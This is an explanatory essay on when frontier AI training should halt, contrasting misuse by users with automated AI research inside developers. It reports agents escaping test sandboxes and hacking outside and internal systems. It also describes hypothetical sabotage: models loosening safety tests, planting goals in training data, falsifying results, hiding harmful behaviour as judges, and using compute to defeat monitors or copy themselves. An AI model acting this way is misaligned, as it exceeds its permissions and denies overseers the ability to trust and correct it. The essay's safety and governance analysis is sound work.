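# Why AI research automation differs from misuse as a trigger for halting frontier training

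## Triggers, halts and the stages of a model's life

Frontier training is the training of AI models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. A handful of companies do it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Since 2023, these companies and some researchers and governments have been drawing up rules for when to stop. Under most of these rules, a developer names in advance an ability a model might gain and commits to a response if that happens. The ability is usually helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. Many of the rules also cover automated AI research, which is a slightly unusual case because it can matter a great deal before anyone outside the company has used the model.

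Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm, as when a swindler has a chatbot write a thousand messages imitating people's banks. Loss of control means that the model itself acts in ways its operators did not intend and may be unable to stop. For example, an office might tell an AI agent (a model that can run programs and take actions as well as answer questions) to free up space on a server, and the agent might get around a lock and delete the backups, though nobody in the office wanted harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the two dangers separate remedies. Preventing misuse depends on the safeguards that developers build and test, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

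AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improve AI systems. For example, an engineer describes an experiment before going home, and overnight an agent writes the code, starts the training job, fixes what breaks and produces a table of results. This is now routine at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The worry is that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic thinks this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

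### From pretraining to release, and after

The first stage of a model's life is pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text and code through a network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until it is good at predicting what comes next in a passage. This takes a large cluster of computers weeks or months. A model at this stage takes no actions in the world, so neither misuse nor loss of control is much of a concern yet, but the weights can be stolen as soon as the first copy is saved.

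Later training turns this predictor of text into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, explains as learning by trial and error to maximise a reward. A well-known weakness of this method is reward hacking, in which the model gets the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, such as by cheating on an assessment. This is a nuisance in a model that only writes essays. But developers now also train models on tasks that involve running programs, where a shortcut can affect a real computer, so this is the first stage at which loss of control can occur.

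It can also occur in testing, with no customer involved, as it did in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic reported three incidents that month in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured and left open to the internet, and that the testers had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards. The company attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

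The next stage is internal use, in which a developer uses its own model inside the company, before or without release and sometimes before testing is finished. AI research automation with the newest model becomes possible at this stage, because a model that no customer has seen can write code and run experiments to develop its successor. The stakes of losing control also rise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the danger of sabotage by a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developer intended) as most pressing, in the near term, for systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system has opportunities to manipulate its successors' training and tamper with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges that misalignment the company knows of, or that appears only in some situations, is less likely to cause catastrophic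 harm through outside use than through the company's own use.

Misuse can also happen before release. Employees have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and Anthropic's policy lists malicious insiders among the threats, though there are far fewer employees than customers. Outsiders see little of how a model is used before release. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, its policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis.

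Release gives customers access to the model, sometimes starting with selected partners before opening to everyone. Large-scale misuse then becomes possible, but the developer can still filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, because the weights stay on machines it controls. It loses that control if someone steals the weights or if it publishes them as open weights. Anyone with a copy can then run the model without the filters and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

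The stages overlap in a working company. While customers use one model, staff may be using a newer one, which may be helping to prepare the pretraining of a third.

### Triggers and halts

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that sets off a required response such as a halt. The literature more often uses "threshold", which implies a weaker commitment. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats a threshold as the point where additional action is warranted, and that action may be no more than a closer look. Developers could base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms get the same ability out of less computing power. They could also base it on the estimated probability and size of the harm, which is closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet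 estimate that reliably for AI. Most frameworks settle for capabilities, meaning what the model can do when tested.

A threshold triggers a halt only if somebody has agreed to halt when it is crossed, and that agreement is less settled than the threshold itself. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements on thresholds in the autumn of 2024. The experts generally agreed that different decisions should have different thresholds, such as whether a system needs further scrutiny, whether its development should pause and whether the developer may deploy it. Most also wanted companies to disclose a breach to the public, but they did not agree on what else a company should do.

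A training halt is a stop to frontier training until stated conditions are met, by one developer or by several under an agreement. It is different from a halt to release or to internal use. In late 2026 Anthropic announced all three. It had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of a model while it strengthened monitoring and controls, and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main reasons for the pretraining delay were to secure the weights and improve alignment. Unlike the pause on release, which addressed misuse by users, the other two delays addressed dangers that exist even without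 users.

Press reports did not always distinguish delays to training from delays to release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to a model's public release, whereas Lotz and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) both describe a delay to pretraining. The difference matters because a company can keep using a model internally while withholding it from customers.

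Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training, during which each model that advances the frontier may not be used to improve future models. This halts one kind of internal use but does not stop training. The Straits Times noted that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

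Halts to training can be partial too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller training and tests continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Anthropic suspended only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks, and had resumed most of the work when Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies interrupted frontier training but kept developing frontier models.

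All of these were also decisions by single companies, and a company that halts alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A coordinated halt shares the delay among developers. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) lays out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model turns out to have one, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers are notified and pause related work of their own. The capability is then analysed and precautions are put in place, and everyone resumes only on reaching certain safety thresholds. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* extends the idea to governments, on the reasoning that signatory states would want to verify one another's compliance.

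### If-then commitments since 2023

Triggers are usually written as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, says roughly that if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs to. He calls capability X a tripwire. His example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, in which case the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. The halt in this scheme is a fallback, so a developer that has its protections ready in time never has to stop.

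If-then commitments were attractive partly for a political reason. People who disagreed about whether dangerous AI was near could still agree on what to do if it arrived, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out. Companies wrote their commitments into safety frameworks, published policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards or halts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In it, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Before the British AI summit that November, the UK's AI Safety Institute asked developers about such policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind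 soon had their own. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks.

By December 2025, twelve developers had published frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Some developers base the stage of the halt on the severity of the capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

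Anthropic, the first company to make such a commitment, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new approach as a more flexible set of responses. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and had done so by the end of the year, but a discretionary pause is different from a trigger that requires one.

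Some firm commitments to delay remain in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also do so if every competitor at that level has strong protections and its own fall short. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and weapons are not part of the definition. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research only in October 2024, a year after its first framework. In November 2026, the company stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the current version, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

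General thinking about triggers developed around misuse. Of the six tripwires Karnofsky sketches, five concern what people could do with a model, such as making chemical or biological weapons, persuading on a mass scale or attacking computers. The sixth is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Yet his first test for any tripwire is whether a model with that capability would endanger society "if widely deployed" without protections. A model doing AI research inside the company that built it can have its effect without wide deployment. This raises the question of whether a trigger for halting should distinguish between danger that comes through users and danger that comes from the developer's own work.

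## Misuse triggers: danger that reaches the world through users

Misuse does damage through a chain of events: a model has a dangerous capability, someone who wants to do harm gets access to it, they use its help to carry out an act, and the act succeeds in causing harm. For example, someone who wants to lock up a hospital's computers and demand a ransom needs a model that can find a way into the hospital's network, an account to use it with, and useful answers to their requests. The hospital must also have left open the flaw they plan to exploit. If any link is missing, the attack fails or has to go ahead without the model's help.

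Only the capability comes from training. The other links come later, and developers and defenders can try to break each of them.

The attacker's first obstacle is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers get around this with jailbreaks, tricks that lead a model to break its rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a real attacker can keep trying.

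Developers therefore add filters outside the model. In its log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 plan in which classifiers score an answer as the model writes it, so that the system can intervene partway through. Slower monitors then review the conversations. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When someone finds a new jailbreak, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers. If refusals stopped nine attempts in ten and the classifiers stopped nine in ten of the rest, one in a hundred would get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because a trick that beats one layer may well beat the next.

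Nobody can filter for intent, because the hospital's own security staff might send much the same requests as the attacker to find the same flaw. Vetting users is a rough substitute. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It gives accounts it considers higher risk a version of the model that refuses more requests.

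All of this fails if the attacker has their own copy of the model, so developers also have to guard the weights. Under Anthropic's plan, access to the weights is temporary and needs approval from several people, and the company places fake weights on its systems as bait for intruders.

The last link is between the act and the harm, and the people who can break it mostly work outside AI companies. If the hospital has fixed the flaw, it doesn't matter which model the attacker used. But thousands of organisations have to do this work. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports on an August open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

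Outside defences work better against some threats than others. In Karnofsky's example, early incidents of fraud might lead banks to improve their detection before the damage became too great. A new pathogen would leave much less time to learn from early incidents.

### What the frameworks require

A training halt does little about most of this chain. It keeps the next model from becoming more capable, but people would misuse the model that has already crossed the threshold. Filters and vetting act on that model directly, and a developer can work on them while training continues.

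The safety frameworks mostly follow this logic. METR compared twelve frameworks and found that all twelve include measures to protect deployed models and eleven include security for model weights, while eight include conditions for halting development.

Two of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, are about misuse, and both concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon. Anthropic plans to respond with classifiers, vetted access, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-class specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. At that point, the company plans to apply protections at least as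 strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

Neither threshold requires Anthropic to stop training, since its firm commitments to delay development apply only past the threshold for automated AI research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, among others. A model reaches the "High" level if it could help a novice create a known biological threat, and the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, so a threshold that is largely about misuse can interrupt training if the safeguards aren't ready.

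In 2026 Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter security rules. The two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in came the same summer, and OpenAI did not restart its large reinforcement learning run until August 28.

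This halt in training was mostly for reasons other than misuse, although it looks like the result of a misuse threshold. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions on its own, and points out that the second danger also exists during internal development. Before restarting the large run, the company introduced new safety and security requirements for the training environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the work that summer as isolating risky programs from the internet, monitoring the models more widely and gathering stronger evidence that they behaved as intended, none of which a filter on customers' requests would have done.

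OpenAI addressed misuse at release, making Astra broadly available with stronger protections on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes much the same approach. It lists containing models in isolated environments as the main task during research and places protection against misuse under external deployment. In May, OpenAI (2026) had still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that it would revise the framework.

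Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the one METR examined, has separate sets of thresholds for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. For weapons, a model reaches the misuse threshold when it would help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". The framework defines its thresholds as levels where a model may pose a heightened risk if nobody takes measures to reduce it, so crossing one is not in itself a reason to stop. But METR counts Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting development, so a halt is still available as a fallback.

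### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case shows how developers handle a dangerous capability when they want to keep training. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

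This misuse risk is unusual because the knowledge is dangerous as well as the model. Someone who learned how the attacks work might not need the model at all. The companies therefore restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

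The rest of the response follows the chain of misuse quite closely. The companies tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. To reduce the harm if an attack happens anyway, they support the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum standards. They had expected to take several more years to move their own systems, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

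They did not announce a pause in training or research. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A training halt would not have repaired the weak cryptography or made anyone forget the findings, so the companies' response seems to fit the immediate problem. It is less clear that their argument covers a stronger model, which might find another weakness before the old systems have been replaced. The companies do not say in their statement whether training such a model should wait. Both also have a commercial interest in continuing to train, and because the methods are secret, most outsiders have to trust their claim that there is no immediate threat.

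### When safeguards on release are not enough

Misuse can still require a training halt, because safeguards on release depend on the developer controlling who can use the model and how, and sometimes the developer can't.

Theft is the most obvious misuse trigger for halting training. Stolen weights come without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and keeping the model from customers doesn't prevent theft. If a developer can't protect its next model, the only sure way to keep it from thieves is to delay training it. This was part of the reason Anthropic delayed pretraining in late 2026.

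How much theft matters depends on the threshold. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it argued that the danger from its lower weapons threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. That seems right for amateurs, who are unlikely to break into an AI company, but it is less reassuring about governments. For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers have security that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat, roughly the fourth level on a scale from the think tank RAND. If a developer is about to train a model that a hostile state would want, and its security is well short of that level, there is a good case for halting until it catches up. The halt would not protect models the developer had already trained, which would need better security immediately.

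A developer that releases a model's weights deliberately gives up control of the model. The simplest remedy is not to release them, which doesn't require the developer to stop training. Open weights are a harder problem for everyone else, because safeguards on a closed model do much less to prevent misuse once an equally capable model is available without them. How long those safeguards remain useful depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

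If downloadable models were six months behind Astra, which came out in September 2026, anyone could download a model with its hacking abilities by about March 2027. OpenAI's filters and vetting would then have given defenders half a year.

Halting frontier training would not extend that time by much, if at all. A developer that trails the frontier is not doing frontier training, so the halt would leave it free to catch up with models that already exist. A halt could prevent the next, more dangerous level of capability from appearing and then spreading in the same way, but the developers of open-weight models would also have to stop once they reached the frontier. So there is a case here only for a broad halt, because a company that halted alone would mostly just lose its lead.

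The developer's own staff pose a different problem because they already have access and often use tools with fewer restrictions. In the same 2025 revision, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop, partly because so few employees could steal a model. Its recommendations are much stricter for models past its threshold for automated AI research, where even a malicious employee with the highest level of access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require rules on internal use, backed by monitoring and limits on what any one person can access, and the rules would have to bind the chief executive too.

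These are all controls on internal use, and they suit the problem better than a training halt. An employee who wants to misuse a model will use one that already exists, and stopping the next training run does not take that model away. The exception is a company whose leaders are misusing the model. They could get around internal controls, but they could also ignore a promise to halt training, so someone outside the company would have to enforce either one.

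That leaves a capability for which no safeguard works. Suppose a model could design a pathogen far worse than anything in nature, and testers kept finding jailbreaks faster than the developer could fix them. The developer could still refuse to release it, as Anthropic did with its new frontier models in late 2026. But it would then have a model that it could never offer to the public and whose weights it had to keep safe for as long as they existed. A single theft or leak could be enough for a catastrophe.

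Meta's framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, the standard examples of misuse. As quoted by METR, Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches the framework's critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. This sensible rule shows that a halt can be the right response to misuse alone. Ideally, the developer would stop before the model gained the dangerous capability, if tests gave enough warning. The developer might also be able to avoid the problem and continue training by leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data.

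It is hard to know, though, whether a safeguard is impossible or just hasn't been invented yet. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that jailbreaks could get commercial models to cooperate with nearly any task. Less than two years later, Astra refused about nine in ten of the jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's cyber tests. Those tests covered only cyber risks, and that refusal rate would be far too low for a pathogen that could kill millions. Still, a developer that halts because no safeguard works should decide at the start what evidence would change its mind, and keep testing new safeguards on the models it already has.

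## Automated AI research: danger inside the developer

Unlike misuse, automated AI research can go wrong without anyone who wants to do harm. When a developer uses a model it has trained to work on the next one, mistakes or tampering in that work can end up in the new model. The problem may carry over again when the new model works on its own successor.

A model in this position can affect its successor in many ways. It writes code for the training run, as well as practice problems and sample answers that become training data. It may also build the tests staff use to judge whether the new model is safe, grade the new model's behaviour during training and monitor its work afterwards.

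Suppose a model has learned that it can sometimes finish a programming task fastest by loosening a test until the program passes. When staff ask it to repair a safety test that keeps producing errors, it loosens that test too, and the next model passes. This can happen without anyone involved wanting a dangerous model, and before any customer has used either model.

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the less restricted tools staff use include "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems with little human involvement, which a customer's chatbot cannot do on the company's servers.

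### Mistakes that people stop catching

The most ordinary danger is that people lose track of what the AI systems are doing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. An engineer who sorts training data by hand may notice that some files look odd, but loses that chance if an agent does the sorting and the engineer reads a summary. Someone who has never had to fix a failing training run may not recognise one.

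The volume of changes makes this worse. Suppose a team makes 100 code changes a week, one of them has a serious fault, and reviewers catch nine in ten such faults. A fault gets through about every ten weeks. If agents make eight times as many changes of the same quality, and reviewers still catch the same share of faults, one gets through nearly every week. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share, because they would have an eighth of the time for each change.

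The company could have AI systems do the reviewing, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. They also report that staff at leading companies already hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, with some delegating all of their coding. The loss of expertise is still a projection, though it seems a fairly safe one if people stop practising.

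### Faults passed to successors

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a misaligned model might sabotage safety work to hide its own aims. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. In one scenario, an agent produces large amounts of training data and plants dangerous knowledge or goals in it. In another, an agent falsifies the results of a safety experiment, or puts bugs in the code to slow the experiment down.

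A model could also sabotage training by doing nothing. Some training methods use AI models to judge other models' answers. If a judge failed to report harmful behaviour, that behaviour would survive training, and staff would see only good marks.

If the same model handled both the training data and the safety tests, a good test result is weak evidence that the data was clean. A developer could check with an older model or human reviewers, but either may be less able to spot a subtle fault.

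Deliberate sabotage of a successor is a projection, but some of the behaviors it would involve already occur. Chan and colleagues list disobeying instructions, cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the known weaknesses of current systems. A system with a habit of cheating could loosen a safety test without any hidden plan, so this milder version of the danger seems much closer.

### Computing power used without authorisation

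Research agents need the company's computers to run experiments, but an agent could use them for something else, which Clymer and colleagues call unauthorised internal deployment. It might study how to defeat the systems that monitor it, look for unknown security flaws or copy itself to new machines. It might also tamper with the servers so that staff no longer know what code is running. Clymer and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from the Iranian scientists whose equipment it had infected.

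This danger differs from that of a faulty successor because the harm can come from the model the company already has, running on computers the company pays for.

Models have already exceeded their permissions inside a developer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. The main model involved was one that the company had used only internally. An agent that secretly ran its own research programme for weeks would be going considerably further, and that remains a projection.

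### Capabilities that outsiders don't know about

The last danger comes from the people who control a developer's newest model, because they may have abilities that nobody outside the company knows about. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

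A two-month lead is small at an ordinary pace of progress, though it would matter more if automated research sped up that progress. Chan and colleagues worry about what a small group could do with a much larger lead. Companies, states and branches of government can check one another only while nobody can plan and act far better than everybody else. People with secret access to a far stronger model might, for example, use it to persuade key officials, who would not know they were dealing with such a model.

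The lead has been observed, but its use to gain power is a projection. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that capabilities might spread quickly enough to preserve the balance.

### Why withholding release is not enough

Withholding a model from customers is a good defence against misuse by customers, but it does nothing about the dangers above, which don't depend on customers having access. A model that the company has declared too dangerous to release can still write code and produce data for its successor.

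Withholding release can also hide the problem. When a model is public, users complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use creates none of these signals, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Public use might provide a warning by revealing that a model cheats on ordinary programming tasks, though a customer who wants help with a tax return will not discover that it behaves badly when it edits training code.

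Governments have also had trouble seeing what happens inside AI developers. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the models that companies used in their own research.

Kwon and Casper give a starker example from a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would require developers to hand over code, data and weights on request, but its ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore violate the bill for years while running a very capable internal system, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

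If a trigger only prevents release, a developer whose model crosses the threshold still has a valuable model and a good reason to use it internally. Withholding the model would look cautious from outside, even as the developer used it for the research that the threshold was supposed to control.

### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues propose four safeguards for developers and tie them to two stages of automation. They say the first two should be in place by the time AI agents do most internal research and engineering. They define that stage as the point where giving up the agents would reduce a developer's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

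By then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models and why they believe the models are safe. To reach that understanding, staff should inspect training data and check experiment code for signs of sabotage. They should not rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

The second safeguard is a reliable way to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Developers could monitor the agents and limit the computing power available to each experiment. They should also have a plan to restrict an agent's access when something looks suspicious, and to shut it down if necessary. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, both safeguards must work even if an agent tries to get around them.

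The other two apply to a later stage, when agents could rapidly improve AI systems until those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. "Rapidly" here means something like within a year, with relatively little computing power and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues stress that this stage may never come.

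Before it does, developers should be ready to tell their home governments quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks seen only in internal models. Governments might need new legal powers to respond in time. Developers should also have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. Theft matters more at this stage because a stolen model could keep improving after the theft.

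These safeguards match the dangers fairly well, but the demand for understanding is hard to reconcile with the reason for automating research. Companies use agents to save their staff's time, and understanding the agents' work thoroughly would take up much of the time saved. The workshop's participants limited this demand to safety-critical details, which helps, but someone still has to decide which details those are, and the loosened test might have looked like routine maintenance to that person.

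None of the four safeguards is a training halt, and the paper describes its two stages as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A developer could turn the stages into triggers by promising to stop training if the safeguards were not ready. Readiness is a serious problem because Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Counting from the paper's publication, those practices would be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

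### What the law covers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must review these assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are normally due every three months, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer may specify another reasonable schedule.

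New York's RAISE Act is very similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the amended law covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight.

Kwon and Casper, writing before the governor signed the amendments, find three main gaps in these laws. The first is that neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long a company uses a model, how much work the model does or how heavily staff rely on the results. A developer that uses a new model to generate a tenth of its successor's training data has to decide for itself whether that is extensive.

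The second gap is timing. Internal systems can change every day, because staff can retrain them or connect them to new tools without waiting for a release. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies throughout February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company has not had to disclose anything if it judged each change too small to matter. The next summary may describe a system very different from the one in the previous summary.

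The third gap is in the information officials receive. Both states require summaries of the risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and neither law gives officials an independent way to verify the summaries. New York does require large developers to register, so the state will know which companies to ask. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. California protects some employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

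Pistillo says it is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, and it defines that phrase to include supplying a system "for own use". On this reading, the Act would cover a research agent that a company gave to its staff in Paris.

The underlying models are a harder case, because the Act applies to general-purpose models only once a company has placed them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A model needs tools and access to do useful research, so developers will usually have done this.

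But the same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers its research agents, but they would be helping to build its next commercial model, a process that seems essential to providing a product.

The Act also excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo compares this exception with EU chemicals law, which separates laboratory-scale experiments from product development. He concludes that the exception is narrow and would not normally cover research to improve a company's commercial models, and Kwon and Casper agree. The boundary is still unclear, since a general discovery can end up in the next product. Another exception covers research, testing and development before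 a system goes into service, which could include much of training.

Geography may matter even more, because Pistillo's arguments depend on someone in the EU using the system or its output. A company that let only its staff in California use its agents and their results might fall outside the Act until it released something in the EU.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a trigger for halting. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and companies that sign it agree to proceed with developing or using a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable under criteria they set themselves. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes for models that stay internal, because the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market.

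### Is internal use easier to supervise?

A reasonable reply to these worries is that a developer can supervise internal use of a model much more easily than public use. It controls every copy of the model. It can record what each agent does, keep the agents on isolated machines and switch them off. Its users are identifiable employees with managers, which Kwon and Casper cite as one reason companies accept weaker safeguards internally. If staff find a fault in a model, they can take it off research work the same day, whereas nobody can recall open weights.

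OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring after the July incident. A developer can make changes this extensive when it runs the machines, but no company could impose all of them on millions of customers.

The reply is most convincing about unauthorised computing, because a company can measure how much computing power each job uses and investigate when the total looks wrong, as long as the agents have not tampered with the measurements. It is less convincing about inherited faults. An agent that loosens a safety test may have had permission to edit it, and the company could control every copy of the model without knowing that the edit was bad.

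A developer may also fail to supervise its models even when it can. Before the July breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had the technical means to watch these models. Competition makes such lapses more likely, because careful supervision takes time that a rival may use to get ahead.

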